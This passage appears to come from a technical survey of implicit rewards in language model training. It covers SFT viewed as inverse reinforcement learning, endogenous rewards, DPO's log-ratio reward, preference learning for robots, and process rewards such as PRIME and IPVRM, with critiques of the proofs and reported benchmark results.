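Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive a version with a reference policy, which makes the reward the same kind of log-ratio that DPO uses. They start from a policy that should match the expert's frequencies of states and actions while paying a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the pretrained model. They measure the mismatch with an f-divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. The problem then becomes a contest between a reward and a policy, as in IQ-Learn, and the best policy for each reward has a known formula. With total variation as the divergence, substituting that formula leaves an objective that depends on the policy only through

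$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term does not depend on the policy being trained, so its gradient is zero, and the first term is the SFT objective. Fine-tuning therefore finds the same policy whatever the reference model. But the reward depends on the reference, so anyone reading a reward off a fine-tuned model has to choose a reference model.

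The derivation uses the identity function as the conjugate of total variation, which is correct only for rewards between −½ and ½. SFT does not keep the log-ratio within those limits, and without them the corresponding divergence is infinite unless the two distributions match exactly. This is the same problem as unpenalised IQ-Learn, so the result restates the earlier equivalence with a reference model added.

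Because the KL term contributes no gradient during SFT, it does nothing to hold the model near its starting point, so Wang and colleagues lower the learning rate instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on the UltraChat dataset, reducing the usual rate of 0.00002 to 0.000005 and 0.000001 respectively, and then ran DPO with unchanged settings. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the length-controlled win rate after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. Results were mixed with SimPO, a variant of DPO. Llama's win rate rose from 23.5% to 28.5%, but Mistral's score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. A lower learning rate also preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining, which could explain the gains without any theory of implicit rewards.

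Other divergences keep the log-ratio in the gradient. The Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, for example, adds a squared penalty on the implied reward, much as IQ-Learn does. Models trained with it were slightly worse after SFT but better after DPO, by 0.7 percentage points for Llama and 1.6 for Mistral on the same AlpacaEval measure. The squared Hellinger divergence gave gains of 0.2 and 2.1 points. The quality of an SFT model therefore does not reliably predict how well it will do after preference training.

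Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem equates the logits with Q-values only up to a constant $C(s)$ that can differ from state to state. To use $V$ as an estimate of how well an answer is going, they assume that this constant varies less between states than the true value does. They tested the idea by splitting solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps, computing $V$ from the logits after each step, and comparing how different models ranked the steps.

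Four models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B on different quarters of UltraChat gave almost the same ranking. The correlation was lower but still positive for models with other fine-tuning data or another base model. But the four models started from the same weights, so they would also agree if fine-tuning had left in place an arbitrary constant from pretraining. A more direct test would compare $V$ with whether the solution's final answer was correct.

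### Rewarding the second half of training

Using log-probability alone as a reward favors short answers, because a log-probability is never positive and each extra token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 20-token answer scores −10 and a 100-token answer scores −50. Li, Vu and colleagues give a short proof that a policy trained on this total will learn to stop immediately wherever ending the answer is at least as likely as any continuation. Putting the value terms back does not remove the bias, because they add the same $V(s_0)$ to every answer.

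Li, Vu and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s).$$

A token's reward is 0.69 if its probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of training, and -0.69 if its probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2. The reward is zero if the probability stayed the same, however unlikely the token is.

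Each of the two log-probabilities implies its own reward, so $\hat r$ is the difference between those two rewards plus a shaping term. It omits whatever the two language models have in common, as does the relative reward that Nuti and colleagues extracted from two diffusion models.

The subtraction does not entirely remove the effect of length. On text sampled from the SFT model, the average reward per token is the KL divergence between the final model and the checkpoint, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to get slightly more reward at the start of training, which could help if the judge favours length.

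Dense-Path REINFORCE trains the SFT model further on this reward. For each prompt, the current policy generates an answer, and the algorithm uses the two frozen models to compute a reward for every token. It then adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the answer and changes that token's probability in proportion to the sum. It has no value network. Leaving the value terms out of the reward shifts the sum by an amount that depends only on the state, which does not change the average gradient.

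Li, Vu and colleagues used 100,000 prompts and answers from Open-Orca, a collection that includes answers written by language models, and reused the prompts for reinforcement learning. They trained four pretrained models with the same hyperparameters. Two of the competing methods, SPIN and GSIL, train on the demonstrations together with the model's own answers. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of its SFT version on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and the LIMA prompts, counting ties as half a win. The table averages the three win rates, so 50 means no improvement over SFT.

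| Training after SFT | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 53.8 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| GSIL | 58.6 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 59.4 |
| Same reward, given only at the end | 59.7 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 62.7 |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | 61.9 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Dense-Path with value terms restored | 59.3 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Dense-Path without the checkpoint | 47.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

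Dense-Path REINFORCE had the highest win rate of the competing methods in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it beat SFT by 0.2 to 0.5 points, though GSIL scored slightly higher than Dense-Path REINFORCE on Gemma.

The bottom row of the table matters most for the theory because it uses log-probability alone, the reward that the equivalence with IQ-Learn directly supports. Training on this reward made all four models worse than SFT on average. The improvement depends on subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability, which the equivalence does not require. The choice of checkpoint is also empirical. Win rates peaked with one from about the middle of training. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that an earlier checkpoint makes the rewards too large and noisy, while a later one is too close to the final model to leave much signal.

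Restoring the value terms should not change the average gradient, but it lowered the win rate by 2 to 8 points. This would be expected if $V$ is mostly noise, since nothing in SFT trains it to be correct. Giving the whole reward at the end should also leave the average gradient unchanged, because the rewards earned before a token do not depend on that token. The advantage of scoring every token must then come mainly from steadier updates. That advantage was 1 to 3 points for three of the models and 12 points for Mistral.

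Li, Vu and colleagues illustrate the token rewards with a single example, a question about overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate. They edited a correct solution by hand so that it multiplied by 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward while most other tokens kept theirs. The probabilities can be used to compare two tokens at the same point in an answer, as in this example. Even then, a token's log-probability reflects everything likely to follow it as well as its own reward.

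### A bound on the reward's error

Li, Vu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why a reward taken from an imperfect policy might still be accurate. It uses the contest between reward and policy from which IQ-Learn starts, including the penalty $\psi$ on the reward. For any policy $\pi$, let $\hat r(\pi)$ be the reward that best separates the expert from that policy after subtracting the penalty, and let $r^\star$ be the reward at the solution of the whole problem. Then

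$$\|\hat r(\pi)-r^\star\|\le\frac1\mu\,\|\rho_\pi-\rho_E\|_*,$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ record how often the policy and the expert use each token in each context. The two norms are a matched pair of ways to measure size. The constant $\mu$ is the strong convexity of $\psi$, which means that the penalty curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic of that strength.

This theorem does not cover the reward used in the experiments. SFT is equivalent to IQ-Learn only without a penalty, in which case $\mu$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem also concerns the optimal reward under the regularised objective, whereas Dense-Path REINFORCE uses a log-ratio between two checkpoints.

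Another problem with the proof is that it assumes the policy at the solution matches the expert exactly, which makes $r^\star$ the reward with the smallest penalty. For a squared penalty, that reward is zero for every token. The bound would then imply that the reward disappears as the policy approaches the expert, as it did in GAIL. A reward of zero also does not favor the expert's tokens over others, so the policy could match the expert exactly only if the expert wrote at random.

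A second inequality concerns what happens after further training. If reinforcement learning raises the total of $\hat r$ by $m$, the total of the true reward rises by at least

$$m-2H\max_{s,a}|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|,$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of an answer. This one is correct for any pair of rewards. But with the 1,024-token limit in these experiments, a largest error of only 0.01 per token already subtracts about 20 from the guaranteed gain. Nobody can check the largest error either, because the true reward is unknown. The case for Dense-Path REINFORCE therefore rests on its win rates.

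### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, do without the checkpoint and, in principle, without fine-tuning. Pretraining also maximises the likelihood of the next token, so they apply the IQ-Learn formula to the logits of any model trained this way and call the result the endogenous reward. To score an answer, they run the model over the prompt and the answer once. Each token's reward is its logit minus the soft value computed from the logits at the next position. Adding these up gives

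$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)+V(x),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the model and $\alpha$ is the temperature.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the logits solve an offline IRL problem. The problem is IQ-Learn without a penalty, so the proof is the algebra already given. The formula for the total implies that, of two answers to the same prompt, the one the model was more likely to write gets the higher endogenous reward. Like any sum of log-probabilities, this reward is also biased towards short answers.

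Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes the arbitrary term $V(x)$. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared SFT rewards across prompts, so this term may have hidden any signal in them.

The framework of Li, Xu and colleagues also covers methods that prompt a model to judge an answer. A generative verifier adds the question "Is the answer correct?" after an answer and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This score is the endogenous reward of a one-token response to a longer prompt. The theory therefore justifies scoring an answer either by its likelihood or by the likelihood of a favourable verdict on it. These two scores can disagree, and only experiments can show which is better.

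### When likely answers are good answers

The algebra alone does not show that a likely answer is a good one, so Li, Xu and colleagues also assume that the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward $r^\star$ and that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context. The endogenous reward then predicts the probability of each preference to within $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$.

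The proof starts from the true gap between two answers, which under the assumption is $\alpha$ times the difference in their log-probabilities under the expert. The model's log-probability for each answer is off by at most $H\varepsilon$, so its estimate of the gap is off by at most $2\alpha H\varepsilon$. The bound follows because the logistic function has a slope of at most ¼.

The condition on $\varepsilon$ is very strict. For a 500-token answer with $\alpha=1$, keeping the error below 0.1 requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.0004. The model's probability for every token would have to be within about 0.04% of the expert's, even for tokens that the expert almost never uses and that the training data hardly cover.

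Soft-optimality is the more important assumption, because it implies that the expert gives the better of two answers more often. Suppose people repeat a misconception twice as often as the correct answer, with equally little variation in wording. The endogenous reward would then score the misconception 0.69 higher, and training the model to predict text more accurately would preserve the mistake. Pretraining data also come from many writers with different aims. Like any text distribution, their combined text is soft-optimal for its own log-probability, but that need not be a reward any of them was pursuing. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a model trained on its own reward could amplify biases from its training data.

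The table gives the percentage of RM-Bench questions on which each scorer picked the better of two answers. EndoRM is the reward read off Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the prompted judges use the same model. Skywork-Reward and Nemotron are trained reward models.

| Scorer | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
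| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative Verifier (prompted) | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| GenRM-Pairwise (prompted) | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |

EndoRM's average is clearly higher than the prompted judges' and 0.1 points higher than the best trained reward model's. (Averaging its four subject scores would give 71.5 instead of 70.2, so the size of that lead depends on the weighting.) Its advantage is mostly in chat. In mathematics and code, EndoRM scored below both trained models in the table, and on the hard pairs it did no better than guessing. The generative verifier, using the same underlying model, reached 57.8% on the hard pairs, so asking the model for a verdict worked better there than using likelihood.

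The experiment also departs from the theorem because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not purely a next-token predictor. Its developers trained it on preferences after SFT, so some of the ability that EndoRM draws on may come from preference data, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

Changing the prompt changes the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model system prompts for four fields and tested each version on preferences from all four. Every version did best on its own field. The academic prompt, for example, gave 76.9% accuracy on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment. The entertainment prompt gave 72.1% on entertainment and only 30.4% on academic preferences, which is below chance. A user can adjust the reward without retraining, but a badly chosen prompt can make the reward favour the wrong response more often than the right one.

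### Training on the endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues claim to prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves the model. They bound how far each policy falls short of the expert in true reward, again assuming a soft-optimal expert. Up to constant factors, the bound is $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model and $H\varepsilon$ for the retrained one. They attribute the difference to compounding errors, which reinforcement learning on a recovered reward is supposed to avoid.

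In the theorem, reinforcement learning maximises the reward without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The total reward is the answer's log-probability plus a constant, so the best policy always gives the single most likely answer. The smaller bound follows because the endogenous and true rewards of any answer differ by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon$, apart from a constant for the prompt. The answer that maximises the endogenous reward therefore has a true reward within $2\alpha H\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

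Comparing two upper bounds does not prove an improvement, because the original model may do much better than its bound. Any improvement also depends on the expert's most common answer being the best one. The process works only once, since the retrained policy is already optimal for its own endogenous reward.

To test the claim, Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. They used a frozen copy of the same model to supply the reward and added a small KL penalty. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, to 10.7 on Minerva. In one example, the original model's answer drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the retrained model gave a short, clear solution.

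Li, Xu and colleagues describe these results as initial. They compare the retrained model only with the original, sampling from both at a temperature of 0.6. If the 5.8-point gain comes from favouring likely answers, sampling from the original model at a lower temperature should produce some of it without any training. That comparison would show how much of the gain requires reinforcement learning.

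## Reading the reward off a policy trained on preferences

A model fine-tuned on demonstrations gives its highest implicit reward to the answer it is most likely to write, even when a rarer answer is better. Preference pairs add the missing information by including answers that people rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on these pairs. The log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's then serves as the reward.

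### From the reward model's loss to DPO

In the usual pipeline, the best policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the $Z(x)$ term, which is the same for both responses to a prompt:

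$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the average of $-\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$. This is the loss used to train an explicit reward model, except that the log-ratio replaces the score from a separate network. Each pair requires only four log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each response, and the policy generates no text during training.

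The gradient also has the same form as the reward model's, including the factor that gives little weight to pairs already ranked correctly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method without this factor, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. On summarisation, this method produced strings of repeated words.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are $0.1\log(0.8/0.5)=0.047$ and $0.1\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.092$. The gap of 0.139 means a person would prefer the first response 53.5% of the time, but the policy produces it four times as often as the second because a low $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference model only lightly. If people preferred the first response 75% of the time, the gap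 would have to be $\log 3\approx1.10$, and the policy would have to produce that response $3^{10}=59{,}049$ times as often as the other.

The first experiments compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that most such pipelines used at the time. In one experiment, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Errors in a learned reward can't explain the gap in that case, so it must come from how well each algorithm optimised the policy.

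In a second experiment, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The largest models in these 2023 tests had 6 billion parameters. The tests measured the quality of the policy's text, not the accuracy of the implicit reward on new responses.

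### What "no loss of generality" covers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues claim that DPO avoids reinforcement learning without loss of generality. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. The claim rests on a theorem that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

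Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$, the soft value of the prompt, from any reward in the class gives that member. In the example, rewards of 5.047 and 4.908 are equivalent to 0.047 and −0.092, since the two rewards in each pair differ by 0.139. The policy's probabilities add up to one, so any log-ratio must satisfy $0.5\,e^{r_1/\beta}+0.5\,e^{r_2/\beta}=1$, and only the second pair does.

The theorem assumes that $\beta$ is positive, that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to rankings. It also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. Under these assumptions, DPO can represent every reward that an explicit model could learn, apart from the prompt-level constant.

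Training may not find a reward even if the policy can represent it. If each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses widens, so the data don't determine how large the gap should be. The theorem also doesn't imply that a log-ratio and an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs will assign the same reward to a response outside those pairs.

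### Rewards for single tokens

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derive the same loss when every token is an action. With $\gamma=1$, the formula from the first section gives each token's log-ratio as

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t).$$

The last expression is the advantage, which is the value of choosing a token minus the value of the state before that choice. Summed over a complete response, the advantages equal the total reward minus $V(s_0)$. Two responses to the same prompt share $V(s_0)$, so it cancels when they are compared, as $Z(x)$ did, and the preference probability is the same as before.

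If people care only about the finished response, $r$ is zero until the last token, and each earlier log-ratio is $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. The log-ratio is positive for a token that improves the response's prospects and negative for one that worsens them. DPO could therefore learn which tokens matter from labels on whole responses.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation. They edited a correct summary so that the poster's offer was 250,000 instead of 38,000 and the job was a management position instead of an entry-level one. The rewards from a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters changed mainly on the tokens containing these two errors. The result is encouraging but qualitative, and the researchers call for larger studies.

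They also tested whether searching for likely text amounts to searching for high reward. The theory predicts this, because the sum of $\beta\log\pi$ over an answer equals its total reward plus $\beta$ times its log-probability under the reference model, minus a constant for the prompt. Beam search looks for likely text by keeping several promising partial answers at once. Keeping five raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15% compared with keeping one. Keeping more than five made the answers much longer and lowered the win rate. A search over an inaccurate reward would likely fail this way, because a more thorough search finds more answers that the reward overrates.

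The same algebra explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely. On text drawn from the reference model, the average implicit reward is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which starts at zero and becomes negative as the policy changes. In the two-response example it is $(0.047-0.092)/2\approx-0.022$. Engineers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. Those responses are then typical of its text, so their average reward falls too. The loss can still decrease if the reward of the rejected responses falls more. Some of the lost probability then goes to responses that are not in the data. A negative implicit reward therefore doesn't mean that a response is bad, and only comparisons with other responses to the same prompt are informative.

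### Preferences between segments of robot behaviour

DPO's cancellation doesn't work for most robot data. A labeller usually compares short segments of behaviour that start in different states and stop before the task is over, so the soft values at the start and end of each segment remain in the formula. One solution is to learn those values, and another is to change the assumption about what people are comparing.

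*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) takes the first approach. Its method, IPL, trains a Q-function and computes each step's reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, as IQ-Learn does. It adds up these rewards over each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the preferences train the Q-function directly. IPL alternates this step with an update of $V$ from an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm. At the end, it extracts a policy by cloning the logged actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage.

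IPL also needs a squared penalty on the implicit rewards. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long segments people should prefer, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it raises every Q-value by 100. Without a penalty, the Q-values can rise indefinitely. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on one hopper task and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a can-moving task.

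*Inverse Preference Learning: Preference-based RL without a Reward Function* compares its method, IPL, with an explicit reward network followed by the same offline algorithm, using human preferences on eight tasks. IPL scored higher on two tasks, within 5% on four, and clearly lower on two. It averaged 79.2, compared with 83.7 for the explicit reward. Its results varied less between runs, and it used 20% fewer parameters. When each method was limited to about 14,000 parameters, IPL did better because the explicit method had to divide them among more networks. These results support using IPL to save memory and tuning, but they give little sign that it produces a better policy.

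Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, take the second approach. They argue that people judge a segment by how close it comes to the best behaviour, and that adding up its rewards misses this. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, two segments that stop short of it both earn zero, although one robot may have walked towards the goal and the other away from it. Their model replaces the reward of each step with its advantage. For a soft-optimal policy with a uniform reference, the advantage is $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$ up to a constant, so the preference probability depends on the policy alone:

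$$P(\text{first}\succ\text{second})=\sigma\!\left(\sum_t\gamma^t\beta\log\pi(a_t^1\mid s_t^1)-\sum_t\gamma^t\beta\log\pi(a_t^2\mid s_t^2)\right).$$

CPL fits the policy to this formula by supervised learning, without a reward network, a Q-function or reinforcement learning. When transitions are deterministic, a segment's total advantage equals its total reward, plus the discounted value of the state where it ends, minus the value of the state where it starts. Complete responses to one prompt have the same starting value and an ending value of zero, so for language models it makes no difference whether we assume labellers compare total reward or total advantage. For robots, the two assumptions can predict different preferences, and CPL's performance then depends on how well the advantage assumption describes the labellers.

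Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the expert's optimal policy from unlimited preferences that follow this model. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that assign high probability to actions absent from the data. CPL therefore gives the rejected segment less weight in the loss, which favours policies that assign high probability to actions in the data.

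In simulated manipulation tasks with many comparisons per segment, CPL did better on most tasks than learning an explicit reward and then running offline reinforcement learning. With camera images as input, it did better on four of six tasks and tied on one. It trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. But Hejna and colleagues generated the preferences from the advantages of a fully trained policy, so the labels matched CPL's assumption about preferences.

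Human preferences are a stricter test. Both research groups used the same D4RL tasks, with 100 or 500 human comparisons per task. The table shows the scores for each method and for the explicit-reward baseline that each group ran.

| Method | Walker, medium-expert log | Walker, replay log | Hopper, medium-expert log | Hopper, replay log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPL | 108.5 | 59.9 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
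| Explicit reward, in IPL's experiments | 109.1 | 68.8 | 103.0 | 70.2 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |
| Explicit reward, in CPL's experiments | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |

CPL does better than its comparison method on three tasks and much worse on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the preferences for that task may not follow their model, because one person produced them using a rule planned in advance. The explicit-reward method also scored up to 14 points higher in one set of experiments than in the other, although both groups used Hejna and Sadigh's implementation, so differences of that size between methods are weak evidence. The CPL tests also used an extra model. A few hundred comparisons were too few, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs.

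### Scoring steps with labels on final answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer, which gives a right-or-wrong label for each response. A process reward model scores every intermediate step, so it can show where a solution went wrong, but training one normally requires a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, propose deriving step scores from final-answer labels alone. They train a language model $\pi_\phi$ so that $\beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the whole response predicts whether the answer is right, then use the same log-ratio to score each step. Training can use DPO on pairs of right and wrong responses, or cross-entropy on single responses, which treats $\sigma$ of the log-ratio as the probability of a right answer.

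The log-ratio of an unfinished response has an exact meaning. If $r(x,y)$ is the log-ratio reward of a complete response, then for any prefix $p$ of a response,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid x)}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,p\big].$$

This holds because each term of the average is the probability that the reference model completes $p$ into $y$, multiplied by $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. This product equals $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid x)$, and summing it over all completions gives $\pi_\phi(p\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid x)$. The right-hand side is a soft average of the rewards for the full responses that the reference model would produce from $p$.

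A soft average can differ a lot from an ordinary one. Suppose right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, and the reference model succeeds 80% of the time after a good first step and 20% of the time after a bad one. The expected rewards after the two steps differ by 1.2. The soft averages differ by 0.99 at $\beta=1$ and by only 0.14 at $\beta=0.1$. With a low $\beta$, a prefix scores well if success is still possible, so a mistake from which the model sometimes recovers lowers the score very little.

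Yuan and colleagues found that adding step labels from Math-Shepherd, an automatically labeled dataset, did not improve their model. They present the log-ratio as working with any training objective, and the formula for prefixes does hold for any objective. But DPO's guarantee of generality depends on comparing responses to the same prompt, which cross-entropy on single responses does not do. Because the policy's probabilities add up to one, the log-ratios of a prompt's right answers cannot all be large. If the reference model is right half the time and every right answer gets the same score, that score is at most $0.1\log 2\approx0.07$ at $\beta=0.1$, which corresponds to a 52% chance of being right. During training, the few sampled right answers can score much higher while unsampled right answers score lower.

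*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups this method with others that infer step scores from weaker signals than step labels. Some of those other methods don't use a log-ratio. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) creates provisional step labels from the correctness of the final answer and corrects for errors in those labels during training. On ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, FreePRM had an average F1 score of 53.0%, which was 24.1 points higher than a model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Final-answer labels can therefore train a useful step scorer without an implicit reward.

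### PRIME

Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards (PRIME), which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the log-ratio during reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy writes several answers to every prompt and a checker marks them right or wrong. PRIME updates the reward model on these marks and computes a log-ratio for every token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the policy update as combining the token rewards with the final mark and comparing each answer with the average of the others for the same prompt. Because the reward model needs only final marks, engineers can refresh it as the policy changes without buying new step labels. But the reward model is a second language model, so PRIME is a separate pipeline that uses an implicit reward.

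*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes PRIME as one of its comparison methods. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO with final marks only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |

PRIME gained less than a point over final marks alone on the two Qwen models and lost slightly on the two Llama models. These results come from researchers who tested small models and were proposing a rival method, so they may understate what PRIME can do with more careful tuning.

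*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also describes how errors accumulate when token rewards are added up, so that a policy can gain reward from a few steps that the reward model overrates. To counter this, a method called PURE credits a solution with its worst step's reward instead of the total. Another limitation is that PRIME needs right-or-wrong marks. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes this requirement by training the log-ratio with the DPO loss on pairs of complete trajectories, using the previous policy as the reference. This requires knowing only which trajectory was better.

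### Training on prefixes

Gao and colleagues object that training an implicit process reward constrains only the total log-ratio of a complete response, while error-finding and reinforcement learning use the log-ratios of its parts. If a two-step solution has a total of 0.6, the loss is the same whether the first step contributes all of it or none. The credit could even go to formatting that happens to be common in right answers. The formula for prefixes doesn't prevent this, because it gives a correct score only if the reward is correct for all the ways the reference model might finish the solution, and the training data contain only a few of them.

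Their remedy, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), applies the final mark to every prefix. After $t$ tokens, the score is the average log-ratio so far,

$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}.$$

Training pushes this score above a margin $m$ at every point in a right answer and below $-m$ at every point in a wrong one. A sound first step gets the wrong label if the solution fails later, but across many solutions the labels for a given prefix reflect how often it leads to a right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the margin and their balanced training data mean the score is not a calibrated probability.

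Taking the average also changes what a token's log-ratio means. If a solution's chance of success stays at 90% as tokens are added, a true value function would give those tokens no credit. But for the average log-ratio to stay constant, each new token's log-ratio has to equal that average. A token's log-ratio in IPVRM therefore partly measures whether the solution is on track, as well as any change the token made to its chance of success.

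Gao and colleagues trained each reward model on one right and one wrong answer per prompt, sampled from the SFT model. They tested the models on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of 4, 16 or 64 sampled answers. EndoRM is the untrained likelihood reward from the previous section, and Q-RM is an explicit reward model that scores tokens.

| Reward | Errors found (F1), Qwen3-0.6B | Errors found (F1), Qwen3-8B | Errors found (F1), Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy of chosen answers, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy of chosen answers, Qwen3-8B |
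|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 30.6 | 30.8 | 28.8 | 21.2 | 40.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 31.9 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| Implicit process reward, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 42.2 | 30.0 | 25.1 | 46.7 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 45.6 | 38.3 | 28.1 | 46.8 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 37.7 | 27.1 | 47.3 |

The results fit the objection. Rewards trained on complete responses are competitive at choosing between complete responses but worse at finding errors, where IPVRM scores up to 14 points higher. The gap is much smaller on the 8-billion-parameter model. ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training answers, so part of IPVRM's advantage may come from better performance on unfamiliar text. IPVRM leads Q-RM by about half a point to a point, which suggests that the training target matters more here than whether the reward is implicit.

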